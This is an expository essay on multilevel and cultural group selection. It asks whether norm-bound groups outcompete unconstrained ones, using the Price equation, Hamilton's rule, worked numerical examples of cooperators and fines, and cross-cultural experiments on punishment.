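# Multilevel selection and whether norm-bound groups outcompete unconstrained ones

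## The claim that rule-following groups win, and what it means

Multilevel selection is a way of analysing evolution that combines the effects of competition among individuals within each group and competition among groups. The two can favour opposite behaviour. A member who shirks may do better than the members who do his share of the work, but a group full of shirkers does worse than its neighbours. This reasoning leads to an old idea about morality, that groups whose members keep cooperative rules will beat groups whose members do as they please, and that competition between groups therefore spreads good conduct.

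Darwin gave the idea its classic form in *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874). He imagined two tribes competing for the same territory, alike except that one had many brave and loyal members who warned and defended each other, and argued that this tribe would conquer the other. A tribe with many members who were "always ready to aid one another", and who would put the tribe's welfare before their own lives, would defeat most of its rivals, "and this would be natural selection". He compared this to disciplined soldiers beating an undisciplined horde, mainly because each man trusts the men beside him. He thought the winners would in time fall to another tribe that had even more of these qualities, and that through such victories the standard of morality would slowly rise everywhere.

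Darwin also saw the problem with this argument. Within a tribe, the man who would die before betraying his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". The bravest men go to the front and die in larger numbers than others. Victory over other tribes might explain how virtue spreads once it is common in one tribe, but not how it became common there or why it does not decline between wars.

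Darwin offered two answers. The first was that people learn that help usually brings help in return, and this "low motive" becomes a habit, which he supposed (wrongly, according to modern genetics) that children could inherit. The second, which he thought more powerful, was praise and blame. A man with no deep instinct for self-sacrifice might still risk his life for glory, and his example would stir the same wish in others. He might do more for his tribe that way than by fathering children. This second answer still holds up because it doesn't depend on biological inheritance. People learn conduct from each other's example, and the group rewards good conduct with approval.

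Many people fear that any company, state or AI developer that accepts ethical constraints will lose to a rival that does not, so it matters whether the argument holds.

### How group selection fell and came back

R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who developed the mathematics of evolutionary theory, accepted that selection between groups could in principle produce self-sacrifice, but doubted that it mattered much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Altruism*, however, mid-century ecologists and some students of animal behaviour, notably Konrad Lorenz, routinely assumed that evolution works for the good of the group or the species, often without noticing that selection among individuals does not guarantee this. V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed the most ambitious such theory in 1962, arguing that animals gauge their own numbers and hold back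 from breeding so as not to exhaust their food. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, point out that Wynne-Edwards knew his theory required selection between groups and that selection within groups would often oppose it. He assumed that selection between groups would usually prevail, and did not check whether it did in any particular case.

John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 attacked the idea of group selection. Williams accepted that only selection between groups could build adaptations for the good of a group, but he denied that such selection is ever strong enough to matter. If one selfish mutant appears in a group of altruists, it receives help from everyone and gives none, so it leaves more offspring than its companions, and its offspring do the same. Individuals reproduce much faster than groups split or die out,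 so the selfish type takes over long before the group suffers for its presence. Richard Dawkins later called this "subversion from within". In early models, altruism could avoid this only under narrow conditions, which *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) lists as small groups, little migration, high relatedness among members, and whole groups that go extinct or reproduce at different rates.

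William Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection seemed to explain altruism without groups. In it, a gene for helping spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Taste may also have contributed to the change of opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* cites historians who found that many British and American researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had come to associate altruism with conformity and totalitarianism.

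Group selection regained support in the 1970s, partly through Hamilton's work. After George Price derived an equation that splits evolutionary change into within-group and between-group parts, Hamilton used it to recast his own theory. He concluded in 1975 that altruists become less common even within families, and spread only because families with more altruists contribute more to the next generation. That same year, David Sloan Wilson published a model in which even brief, loose groupings could favour altruists. Michael Wade soon showed in laboratory populations of flour beetles that selecting among groups produces its own evolutionary response. By 1998, when Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a book-length defence of group selection, philosophers of science had largely accepted the idea, though most evolutionary biologists had not, according to the Internet Encyclopedia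 of Philosophy.

Supporters of kin selection and of group selection still disagree about what their dispute is about. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) treats the two as descriptions of one process and calls the long debate "largely over nothing". Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies, think this conclusion is too quick, because two mathematically equivalent models can still describe different causes of the change or be used to answer different questions. The dispute matters less for the fate of rule-following groups than its length suggests, because free riders, members who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, are a problem under either description.

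Culture made group selection more plausible for humans. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, from the 1980s, and later Joseph Henrich argued that groups could compete through what their members learn. Migration tends to erase genetic differences between neighbouring groups because newcomers bring their genes with them, but they may not keep their customs. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes two ways local behaviour can survive steady migration: newcomers copy the majority, or their neighbours punish them until they comply. Groups can then remain culturally different even after exchanging members for generations.

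### Norms, institutions and the trouble with altruism

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group shares and whose violation draws disapproval or punishment. People's behaviour can differ from their norms. Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, whose stated norm is to prefer sons, although parents invest more in daughters. An institution is an organised set of rules, monitoring and sanctions that changes members' incentives. Institutions include gossip and taboos as well as courts and police forces. A norm-bound group is one whose members mostly follow enforced rules against self-serving conduct.

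Cultural group selection occurs when learned traits that benefit a group spread because the groups that have them grow, conquer others, attract members or are imitated. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (2017) sets only two requirements: groups must be in different cultural states, and those states must spread between groups at different rates. A fishing community's voting rule or average level of harvesting can count as such a state, and it can spread without anyone dying.

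Altruism is harder to define because rival schools use the word differently. Suppose four people share a field, and one of them spends 1 unit of effort on a ditch that adds 8 units to the harvest, which all four split equally. Let these units stand for offspring. The digger gets back 2 units and ends up 1 ahead, while each of the others ends up 2 ahead. Researchers in the kin-selection tradition reserve "altruism" for behaviour that lowers an individual's own lifetime reproduction, so they wouldn't call the digger an altruist. Multilevel theorists would, because they compare her with the other members of her group, and she finishes 1 unit behind each of them. If the ditch had added only 2 units, she would have got back half a unit for the 1 she spent, and both schools would have called her an altruist.

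Other researchers on human cooperation use "altruism" even more loosely. Smith notes that they count any act that leaves a person worse off in the short term, even if reciprocity, reputation or victory over another group later makes up for the loss. This looser usage causes much of the dispute over whether people are "really" altruistic toward strangers. None of these usages concerns motives, unlike the everyday meaning of the word.

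The definitions affect how much sacrifice we attribute to members of a norm-bound group. If everyone punishes rule-breakers, and also punishes those who fail to punish, then obeying is in each member's own interest, and nobody who obeys is an altruist in either of the biologists' senses. Boyd, whom Smith quotes, now presents cultural group selection as competition among groups with different stable social arrangements, and expects it to produce useful norms rather than self-sacrificing people. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis disagree, arguing that punishing is itself a sacrifice made for others. Wilson and Wilson summarize the biology in a rule that selfishness beats altruism within a group and altruistic groups beat selfish groups. But they allow one main exception, equilibrium selection, which is competition among groups that have each settled into a different self-sustaining arrangement.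 Much of the modern case about human norms falls under this exception, where Darwin's brave man need not do worse than others in his own group.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The mildest claim is that cohesive and cooperative groups tend to outcompete less organised ones. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) restates this as the core of cultural group selection. Smith, who is sceptical of much else in the theory, calls some of the evidence irrefutable, since larger and better organised societies with better technology have displaced smaller and simpler ones throughout history. His examples include the replacement of foraging by farming and the colonisation of the Americas. These cases show that groups compete and that some kinds of society win, but not how much cooperation contributed, because population size and technology changed along with it.

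Whether groups with enforced rules beat groups without them is a separate question. People also cooperate out of kinship, friendship or common danger, without any rules, and a fair test would have to compare enforcement with these. Punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, including behaviour that does the group no good, so the claim holds only if competition favours useful rules over useless ones and the gains from good rules outweigh the burden of enforcing them. In one version of the theory, which Smith draws from Peter Turchin and others, institutions that take many resources to maintain persist because of competition between groups, above all war. Without that competition, they would probably become simpler and need fewer resources.

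Neither claim implies that groups which restrain themselves toward outsiders beat ruthless ones. Darwin listed patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy as the qualities of his victorious tribe, and in the argument each of them serves fellow members. A tribe could have them all and still slaughter its neighbours. The colonisation of the Americas is a good example of organised groups winning, but those groups showed little restraint toward the people they colonised. Researchers use the term parochial altruism for costly help to insiders combined with hostility to outsiders.

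However, *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) collects evidence that friendly relations with other groups can benefit a group through trade, information, marriage ties and joint defence. These benefits depend heavily on circumstances, and trading partners also go to war. "Unconstrained" can mean that a group has no enforced rules among its own members, or that it accepts no limits on how it treats outsiders. A well-drilled army of conquest is unconstrained only in the second sense, so evidence that disorderly groups lose doesn't show how such an army will fare.

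### The argument in four steps

The argument that norm-bound groups outcompete unconstrained ones requires four things to be true: members follow their group's rules, rules differ between groups, these differences affect how well the groups do, and success spreads the rules that produced it. Each of these claims can fail for different reasons.

A cooperative group's rules have to keep free riders in check. If members who cheat prosper, cooperation breaks down within the group, as Williams and Maynard Smith expected, and the group may not last long enough to outcompete others. The usual remedies are reciprocity, reputation and punishment.

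The rules must then remain different from group to group despite migration, intermarriage and imitation. If every group has the same rules, however good, competition between groups cannot favor one set of rules over another.

Inferring that a group's rules are good from its victory alone assumes that the rules caused the victory. A group may flourish for reasons unrelated to its norms, such as soil, climate or luck. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hurricanes determine which groups survive, regardless of how many altruists each contains, so there is no selection between groups for altruism, however many groups perish. Darwin admitted that it is very difficult to say why one tribe rose and another did not.

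Finally, a group's rules have to spread when it succeeds. Victors may kill or absorb the losers, outsiders may join a thriving group and take up its ways, or a struggling group may copy a prosperous one. Which of these happens depends partly on what outsiders can see. The Maine lobstering study gives the example of radio antennas, which neighbouring crews can see on boats and imitate. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only because crews without one go out of business. A group can also succeed without spreading its rules, as when conquerors drop the discipline that won them the war or absorb so many of the defeated that the old rules lapse. Copying poses a problem for the argument even when it works well, since every group that adopts its neighbour's rules leaves less difference between groups for later competition to act on.

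## How selection within groups and between groups adds up

Darwin's brave men become less common within their tribe but gain from its victories. Whether bravery spreads depends on which effect is larger, and George Price's equation measures both on the same scale. Price extended the equation to several levels of selection in 1972, according to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022).

### The Price equation for two levels

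Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size, and each person either cooperates or does not. Let P be the share of cooperators in a group, and W the average fitness of its members, meaning the number of offspring each leaves. Write p̄ and w̄ for the averages over the whole population, and Δ for the change from one generation to the next. Then

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(W ΔP)

Cov(W, P) is the covariance, across groups, between fitness and the share of cooperators. It is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. E(W ΔP) is the average change in the cooperators' share within groups, weighted by group fitness. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the covariance as the change due to selection between groups, and the average as the change due to selection among individuals within them. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection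 as the covariance.

Fitness in the equation doesn't have to mean number of children. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies the equation to groups that grow because people move to wherever payoffs are higher. The equation is this flexible because it only rearranges what an observer already knows about two generations. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that it therefore can't be used to estimate anything unknown or to predict the generation after those two. Prediction requires a model of how cooperation affects fitness.

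### The threshold for a costly trait

In the simplest model, each cooperator gives up c in fitness to create a benefit b, which is shared equally by everyone in the group, including the cooperator. If w₀ is a person's fitness in a group with no cooperators and P is the fraction of the group that cooperates, then a cooperator has fitness w₀ + bP − c and a free rider has w₀ + bP.

The average fitness of a group is w₀ + (b − c)P, so groups with more cooperators do better whenever b is larger than c. The between-group term is (b − c) times V_B, the variance of P across groups. Inside every mixed group, though, cooperators trail free riders by c, and the within-group term comes to −c times V_W, the average variance within groups. Together they give

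w̄ Δp̄ = (b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − c(V_B + V_W)

Dividing by the total variance, V_B + V_W, leaves bF_ST − c, where F_ST is the share of all variation in the trait that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same share of cooperators and 1 when each group contains only one type of person. So cooperation spreads when

b × F_ST > c

Sewall Wright introduced F_ST to describe the genetic structure of populations. In *Why cultural distance can promote*, Beheim and Bell (2024) credit Hamilton with the threshold and note that researchers now calculate F_ST for folk tales, music and chimpanzee tool use.

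### Two groups of a hundred

Two hypothetical groups have 100 people each, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10 and gains 5 times the group's share of cooperators, and each cooperator loses 1. In the more cooperative group, cooperators have a fitness of 13 and free riders 14. The 80 cooperators leave 1,040 offspring and the 20 free riders leave 280, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78.8%. In the other group, the fitnesses are 10 and 11, and the share falls from 20% to 18.5%.

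The share of cooperators has fallen within each group. But the more cooperative group has produced 1,320 offspring and the other 1,080, so cooperators have risen from 50% to 51.7% of the two groups combined. In the Price equation, the between-group term is +0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16. Their sum, 0.20, divided by the average fitness of 12, gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

F_ST, which is also 0.36 here, is the difference between the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group and the share in the average free rider's group. The average cooperator lives in a group where 68% of people cooperate, because most cooperators live in the first group, while the average free rider lives in a group where 32% do. Cooperators therefore receive 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more in benefits than free riders do, and they lose only 1 by cooperating.

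If the groups instead start at 60% and 40%, with the same costs, benefits and overall share of cooperators, F_ST is only 0.04. Cooperators receive just 0.2 more in benefits than free riders but still lose 1 by cooperating, so they fall from 50% to 48.3% of the population. With these payoffs, cooperators increase only if F_ST exceeds 0.2, which two equal-sized groups averaging 50% reach at about 72% and 28%. That is a large difference for neighbouring groups to maintain, and it would need to be larger if the benefit were less than five times the cost, which is already a generous ratio.

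### Why the gain runs out

If the first pair of groups stay apart and keep growing at these rates, the overall share of cooperators climbs to about 59% by the eighth generation. By then more than four fifths of the population belong to the more cooperative group, where the share of cooperators has fallen to 69% and is still falling. The other group is now such a small part of the population that outgrowing it further does little to raise the overall share, which starts to fall until cooperators eventually disappear. Selection between groups reduces the variation between groups that it depends on, but selection within groups continues as long as any group is mixed.

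The rise also depends on the more productive group being able to grow. If each territory can feed only 100 people, each group's offspring compete with one another for 100 places, and the more productive group gains nothing from its extra offspring. Cooperators then make up 78.8% of one group and 18.5% of the other, an average of 48.7%, which is below their starting share. Beheim and Bell acknowledge that their model leaves out such local competition. A similar loss can occur when groups compete mainly with their neighbours, since a cooperative group's neighbours may be just as cooperative and so just as hard to beat. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, this cancellation effect makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, but not impossible.

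Migration reduces the differences between groups faster. Suppose one in ten members of each group, cooperators and free riders alike, swap groups every generation. Leaving selection aside, one exchange changes the groups' shares of cooperators from 80% and 20% to 74% and 26%, and cuts F_ST from 0.36 to 0.23. A second exchange lowers it to 0.15, below the threshold, and cooperators begin to decline overall. Migration has this effect only when it is indiscriminate. If cooperators seek out groups with many other cooperators, it increases F_ST.

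Cooperation can last in this model only if something keeps restoring the differences between groups. Chance can do this when a new group starts with a few founders, who will rarely match the population they came from. Rules can also do it by changing what happens inside the group.

### What a fine changes

Suppose each free rider now pays a fine of 1.5. Cooperators in both groups are then half a unit better off than free riders, so the within-group term becomes positive. Selection now favours cooperation both within and between groups.

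| Starting shares of cooperators | Fine | Between-group term | Within-group term | Overall share, next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | none | +0.36 | −0.16 | 51.7% |
| 60% and 40% | none | +0.04 | −0.24 | 48.3% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.5 | +0.495 | +0.08 | 55.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | +0.055 | +0.12 | 51.6% |

A fine f on free riders changes the threshold to b × F_ST > c − f, so cooperation can spread even if free riders still do better than cooperators in the same group. A fine of 0.9 leaves free riders only slightly better off and lowers the F_ST that cooperation needs from 0.2 to 0.02, which the groups at 60% and 40% easily exceed. This calculation leaves out the burden on whoever catches the free riders and collects the fines.

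The within-group term with a fine is (f − c)V_W, which does not contain b, so a fine larger than c spreads useless behaviour as readily as useful behaviour. The benefit b matters only in the comparison between groups. Once everyone in a group obeys, nobody is fined and average fitness is w₀ + b − c. In the example that is 14, against 10 for a group with neither cooperators nor fines. If the required behaviour were useless, the obedient group's average fitness would be 9, and it would lose to the group with neither.

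Real sanctions are often heavier where a norm is common. Beheim and Bell give the example of queue-jumping, which provokes immediate anger where it is rare but may be the ordinary way of taking turns where it is common. Suppose the fine is twice the group's share of cooperators. In the group with 80% cooperators, the fine is 1.6, more than the cost of cooperating, and the share rises to 80.7%. In the group with 20%, the fine is only 0.4, and the share falls to 19.1%. One group moves toward full cooperation and the other toward none, so enforcement itself renews the differences that selection between groups depends on, which is the setting for equilibrium selection.

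When the best choice depends on what others do, a high F_ST no longer always helps. Beheim and Bell worked out its effect for a family of such interactions. In a stag hunt, where hunters catch the stag only if they all turn up, strong differences between groups help cooperation because groups of reliable hunters can outcompete the rest. When people only need to do the same as everyone else, such as driving on the same side of the road, strong differences can slow the spread of the better convention because some groups keep the worse one even as it declines elsewhere. Strong differences can also do harm when people need partners unlike themselves. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia depend on a harpooner, a helmsman, a carpenter and a blacksmith, and if each skill were confined to its own group, no group could put a full crew to sea.

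### Weak and strong altruism

Groups that form at random still differ a little by chance. For random groups of n people, F_ST is 1/n, so cooperation spreads only if b/n > c. Since b/n is the cooperator's own share of the benefit she creates, this means she must get back more than she gives up.

Multilevel theorists call such behaviour weak altruism. The cooperator does worse than the free riders in her group but better than if she had not cooperated. A strong altruist does worse on both comparisons. The woman who digs a ditch for a field shared by four is a weak altruist if it adds 8 units to the harvest and a strong altruist if it adds only 2. In the groups of 100, each cooperator gets back 0.05 units for the 1 she gives up, so her cooperation is strong altruism and could not spread in randomly formed groups, where F_ST would be 0.01.

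Weak altruism can persist in groups that last only briefly, because each reshuffling produces new chance differences. Smith explains that strong altruism ordinarily requires cooperators to end up together more often than they would by chance. But *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) uses mathematical analysis and simulation to show that strong altruism can also evolve in Hamilton's own model of temporary, randomly formed groups.

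Group size matters a great deal to this distinction. A family of four can count on a fair amount of weak altruism. In a town of 10,000, where people share most benefits with everyone, a contribution would have to produce more than 10,000 times what the contributor gave up before that person gained from it. Large groups therefore need enforced rules, or some other reason for cooperators to benefit one another, far more than small ones do.

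### Is it kin selection in other words?

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* notes that F_ST approximately equals relatedness in large groups, which turns the threshold into Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. Relatedness here measures how much more people who interact share the trait than they would by chance, so it can be high among people with no recent common ancestor. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* splits *rb* − *c* into a between-group term, (*b* − *c*)*r*, and a within-group term, −*c*(1 − *r*). For the groups at 80% and 20%, Hamilton's rule gives 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.20, the same as the earlier sum of the between-group and within-group terms.

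Biologists disagree about whether the match holds in general. Stuart West, Andy Gardner and James Marshall argue that it does. *Price's equation made clear* argues that kin selection and group selection both follow from the equation for ordinary natural selection, so neither is an extra force. Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen think the match holds only under limited conditions. In 2010 Nowak and two colleagues wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists replied the following year that inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of success that counts an individual's effects on its relatives, is as general as the theory of natural selection.

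Both camps accept the match when benefits add up, as they do in the two groups of 100, but Hamilton's rule is harder to apply when they don't. If a sea wall holds only when at least ten people work on it, adding a tenth worker saves the wall but adding a fourth has no effect, so there is no single b to put into the rule. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, says that no meaningful definition of costs and benefits makes the rule predict the right direction of change in every such case. Defenders of the rule use linear regression to fit the best straight line through the data on helping and offspring, and treat its slopes as the cost and benefit. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that the regression always agrees with the direction of change only because the researcher already knows the change before fitting the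 line, so it yields no new prediction.

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) created artificial data for 2,500 parents at each of eleven levels of a trait. Their expected number of offspring rose with the square of the trait, with no linear effect, but a straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.984. The Price equation still balanced exactly, so its balancing does not show that its terms describe real effects. Van Veelen derives a family of rules that all give the correct direction of selection, and argues that researchers should choose the one whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.

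One member of this family adds a bonus that people receive only when both partners cooperate. The weight on this bonus is (1 − *r*)p̄ + *r*, which grows as cooperators become more common. Suppose *r* is 0.1, the cost is 1, the ordinary benefit is 1 and the bonus is 3. When cooperators are very rare, the weighted benefits total about 0.4, which is less than the cost, so cooperation fails. When half the population cooperates, they total 1.75 and cooperation spreads. The dispute matters in practice because someone who used a single fixed benefit would miss that a norm may be unable to get started in a population where it would thrive once common.

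Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply to a different group of critics but also list several ways for inclusive fitness to handle these bonuses, including an extra term in Hamilton's rule, as in van Veelen's version. Their model assumes weak selection and divides the bonus equally between the partners. In their simulations, less mixing raised relatedness but hindered cooperation, because it also made relatives compete with one another. The camps are closer on method than their language suggests, and van Veelen is right that the classical rule, though always correct, is not necessarily the most informative one. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discuss equivalence, 53 accept it only with qualifications, 12 affirm it without reservation and 3 reject it.

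Neither method of accounting identifies causes by itself. Suppose sharp eyesight adds 1 to its owner's fitness and does nothing for anyone else, and 80% of one group and 20% of another have it. The group with more sharp-eyed people will have higher average fitness, so the between-group term will be positive even though group membership doesn't affect anyone's fitness. To detect a group effect, a researcher has to compare people who have the same trait but live in different groups. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that Price himself told Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

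We therefore learn little about rule-following groups by choosing one description over the other. Both calculations give 0.20 for the two groups of 100, but neither shows how one group came to have 80 cooperators or whether its surplus offspring can take over its neighbour's land. Van Veelen makes a similar point about cultural group selection. He thinks inclusive fitness is irrelevant to many of the questions that evidence could answer, such as how people learn from one another, how similar group members are and how norms affect their behaviour.

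## How rules hold inside a group

In the example of the two groups, imposing the fine took no effort and carried no risk. In a real group, someone has to notice the free rider, confront him and risk his anger, and everyone else then benefits from his better behaviour whether or not they helped. People are therefore tempted to leave enforcement to others, just as they are with cooperation. Researchers have proposed several solutions but disagree about which ones people actually use.

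### Reciprocity and reputation

Two people can enforce a rule between themselves by helping each other only as long as both keep it. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments showed that this works well when the same pair meets repeatedly. It works much less well when many people share a benefit. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) points out that in such cases a person can only cooperate with everybody or with nobody. For example, a villager who stops repairing the sea wall because one neighbour shirks withdraws his help from everyone behind the wall.

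Reputation lets a group target rule-breakers more precisely. If people know who shirked, they can leave him out of the next hunt or refuse him a loan, which may even save them the resources they would have spent helping him. Smith lists this kind of exclusion among the arrangements that make enforcement worthwhile, provided that people know one another's records and can keep offenders out.

Reciprocity may be fragile even between two people. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated its evolution in a game where the first player sends any part of an endowment to the second, who then sends something back. Each transfer doubles on the way. Each player has a fixed opening gift and a fixed way of answering the partner's last gift. Escalating players return more than they received, and de-escalating players return less. Most earlier models left out ambiguous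 players, who return more than they received when the gift was small and less when it was large.

The simulated groups had 24 members, and each pair met 100 times. Escalating players usually spread first. Once everyone was giving generously, how steeply a player escalated hardly mattered, because nobody could give much more. The steepness then drifted at random until ambiguous players could spread. De-escalating players then replaced the ambiguous ones, and giving collapsed. Letting each pair meet 1,000 times made almost no difference.

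Competition between groups did little better by itself. It sustained cooperation only when relatively few people migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. People who moved between the game and the contest took their gains with them, so their old group lost the advantage its cooperation had earned.

When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated meetings with group competition, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions and often far exceeded the sum of what each mechanism produced alone. Reciprocity created generous groups, and competition favoured them strongly enough to offset the slow drift that would otherwise have eroded their generosity. Only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, but reciprocity, like the fine in the earlier example, made these small differences enough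 to sustain cooperation.

The researchers then had people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once, with 73 as first movers and 70 as second movers. First movers gave much more to partners from their own group, and second movers escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders. Of the three simulated histories, only the combination reliably produced this pattern. This is good evidence for the combination over either process alone, but the sample is small, and the participants could have learned these habits during their own lives by dealing with their neighbours.

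### Copying the majority

Conformist learning, the tendency to adopt whatever most people around you do, could keep a rule in place without anyone enforcing it. Smith takes an example from Richerson and Boyd of two communities that exchange migrants. In the religious community people help one another at their own expense, and in the other nobody helps anybody. Newcomers to each adopt the local ways. A religious person would do better by lapsing, and some do, but conformity keeps most people helping. Following the majority is a sensible way to learn how to farm or hunt, but here it leads people to act against their own interests.

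The evidence that people conform blindly is weak. People in economic games who can see what others do mostly copy whoever earns the most. The top earners tend to be the most selfish players, so copying them often reduces cooperation. Smith finds little sign of blind conformity when people's own money is at stake, and argues that if it regularly made people worse off, more selective ways of learning would probably replace it.

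### Punishment can stabilise "anything else"

Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" models the effect of moralists, who follow the group's rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Where moralists are common, a rule holds whether or not it helps the group, as long as being punished is worse for a person than obeying.

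As with the fine in the earlier example, this condition doesn't depend on whether the rule benefits the group, so villagers who punish one another for failing to burn a tenth of the harvest will keep burning grain. Boyd and Richerson use competition between groups to explain why so many real rules are useful.

Punishment can fail because of second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others (Henrich and Boyd 2001). The moralists are meant to prevent this. In the group of 100 with 80 cooperators, suppose a punisher gives up 0.5 in fitness to lower a free rider's by 1.5. Punishing all 20 free riders takes 10 units of fitness, or 0.125 from each cooperator if they share the work equally. Free riders end up with a fitness of 12.5 and punishing cooperators with 12.875, so free riding is no longer an advantage. But a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others ends up with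 about 13. If cooperators like her become common, the punishment stops and free riding becomes an advantage again.

Punishment is also hard to establish when punishers are rare. If 20 cooperators fine 80 free riders, each cooperator spends 2 and ends up with 8, while each free rider ends up with 9.5. With these numbers, punishers do better than free riders only when they make up more than half of the group.

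Moralists punish second-order free riders, which protects a rule that most people already enforce. But this doesn't explain how enforcement became common, and it requires people to notice who failed to punish, which is harder than noticing who failed to work.

Punishment is easier to sustain when offences are rare, because punishers lose less. With one free rider among 100 people, the others share a loss of 0.5, about 0.005 each, so anyone who leaves the punishing to others gains almost nothing. Even a weak opposing force can then keep people punishing. Henrich and Boyd showed that a slight tendency to copy the majority could do this, even if it is too weak to directly sustain cooperation that requires personal sacrifice.

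Punishers may also benefit personally, for example because a reformed free rider is more useful to them. Henrich and Boyd note that in the 1992 model these benefits can make punishment increase at first, but only to a modest frequency, because once a few people are willing to punish, the rest can leave it to them.

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles 2010) addresses how punishment of free riders can begin when few people are willing to punish. In earlier models, punishers attacked every free rider whether or not anyone joined them. In this one, members first signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only if enough others signal too. Each punisher also loses less as more people take part. A lone would-be punisher therefore loses little, and a few in the same group can begin to enforce a rule together.

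An institution can pay the punisher. Smith reports that in many communities that manage a shared forest, pasture or fishery, the people who catch offenders keep the fines. In the example above, a punisher who spends 0.5 to collect 1.5 makes a profit of 1. She no longer has a reason to leave the job to others, but she has a reason to accuse innocent people, so somebody has to watch her too. Formal models by Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann suggest that people who start without such an institution can come to invest in one voluntarily.

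### Three versions of the theory

Researchers who use the term "cultural group selection" do not all rely on the same mechanisms from this list, so they expect different behaviour. Smith distinguishes three versions, which he calls maladaptive, normative and mechanism-neutral.

| Version | Why members keep the rules | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind social learning (maladaptive) | They copy the majority or prestigious people, even at their own expense | Some members are real altruists, and cooperation lasts without rival groups |
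| Enforced norms (normative) | Others will punish them if they don't | Obedience is self-interested, people punish any breach of a norm, and cooperation lasts without rival groups |
| Mechanism-neutral | Left open | Costly institutions decline if competition between groups stops |

The first two versions also imply that groups should settle on many different rules, including useless and harmful ones. Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures that found striking agreement that helping kin, returning favours and being brave, among other things, are moral. This is some evidence against the idea that punishment can, in practice, stabilise whatever rule a group adopts. But it isn't conclusive, because we would expect the same agreement if groups with worse rules had already disappeared.

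The version with enforced norms makes the more distinctive prediction that people will punish others for breaking a norm even when the offence doesn't threaten the punishers and they would gain nothing if the offender's behaviour improved.

### Punishment in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) is the largest comparison of how punishment affects cooperation. In the study, 1,120 students in 16 cities played the same game for real money. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

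The same four people played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then anonymously pay one token to take three from any of them. Contributions fell almost everywhere without punishment and held steady or rose with it, though their levels differed greatly from place to place.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
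|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment produced no significant increase in contributions. Players punished free riders fairly similarly everywhere. Cities differed most in how often players punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In some cities, players punished these contributors as harshly as free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

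Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players who had just been punished spent more on punishing high contributors in the next round, probably because they guessed, often correctly, who had fined them. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Data from sixteen groups of students can't show which of these causes which, but the pattern suggests that private punishment works best where courts and police already work well, which would make it a poor substitute for them.

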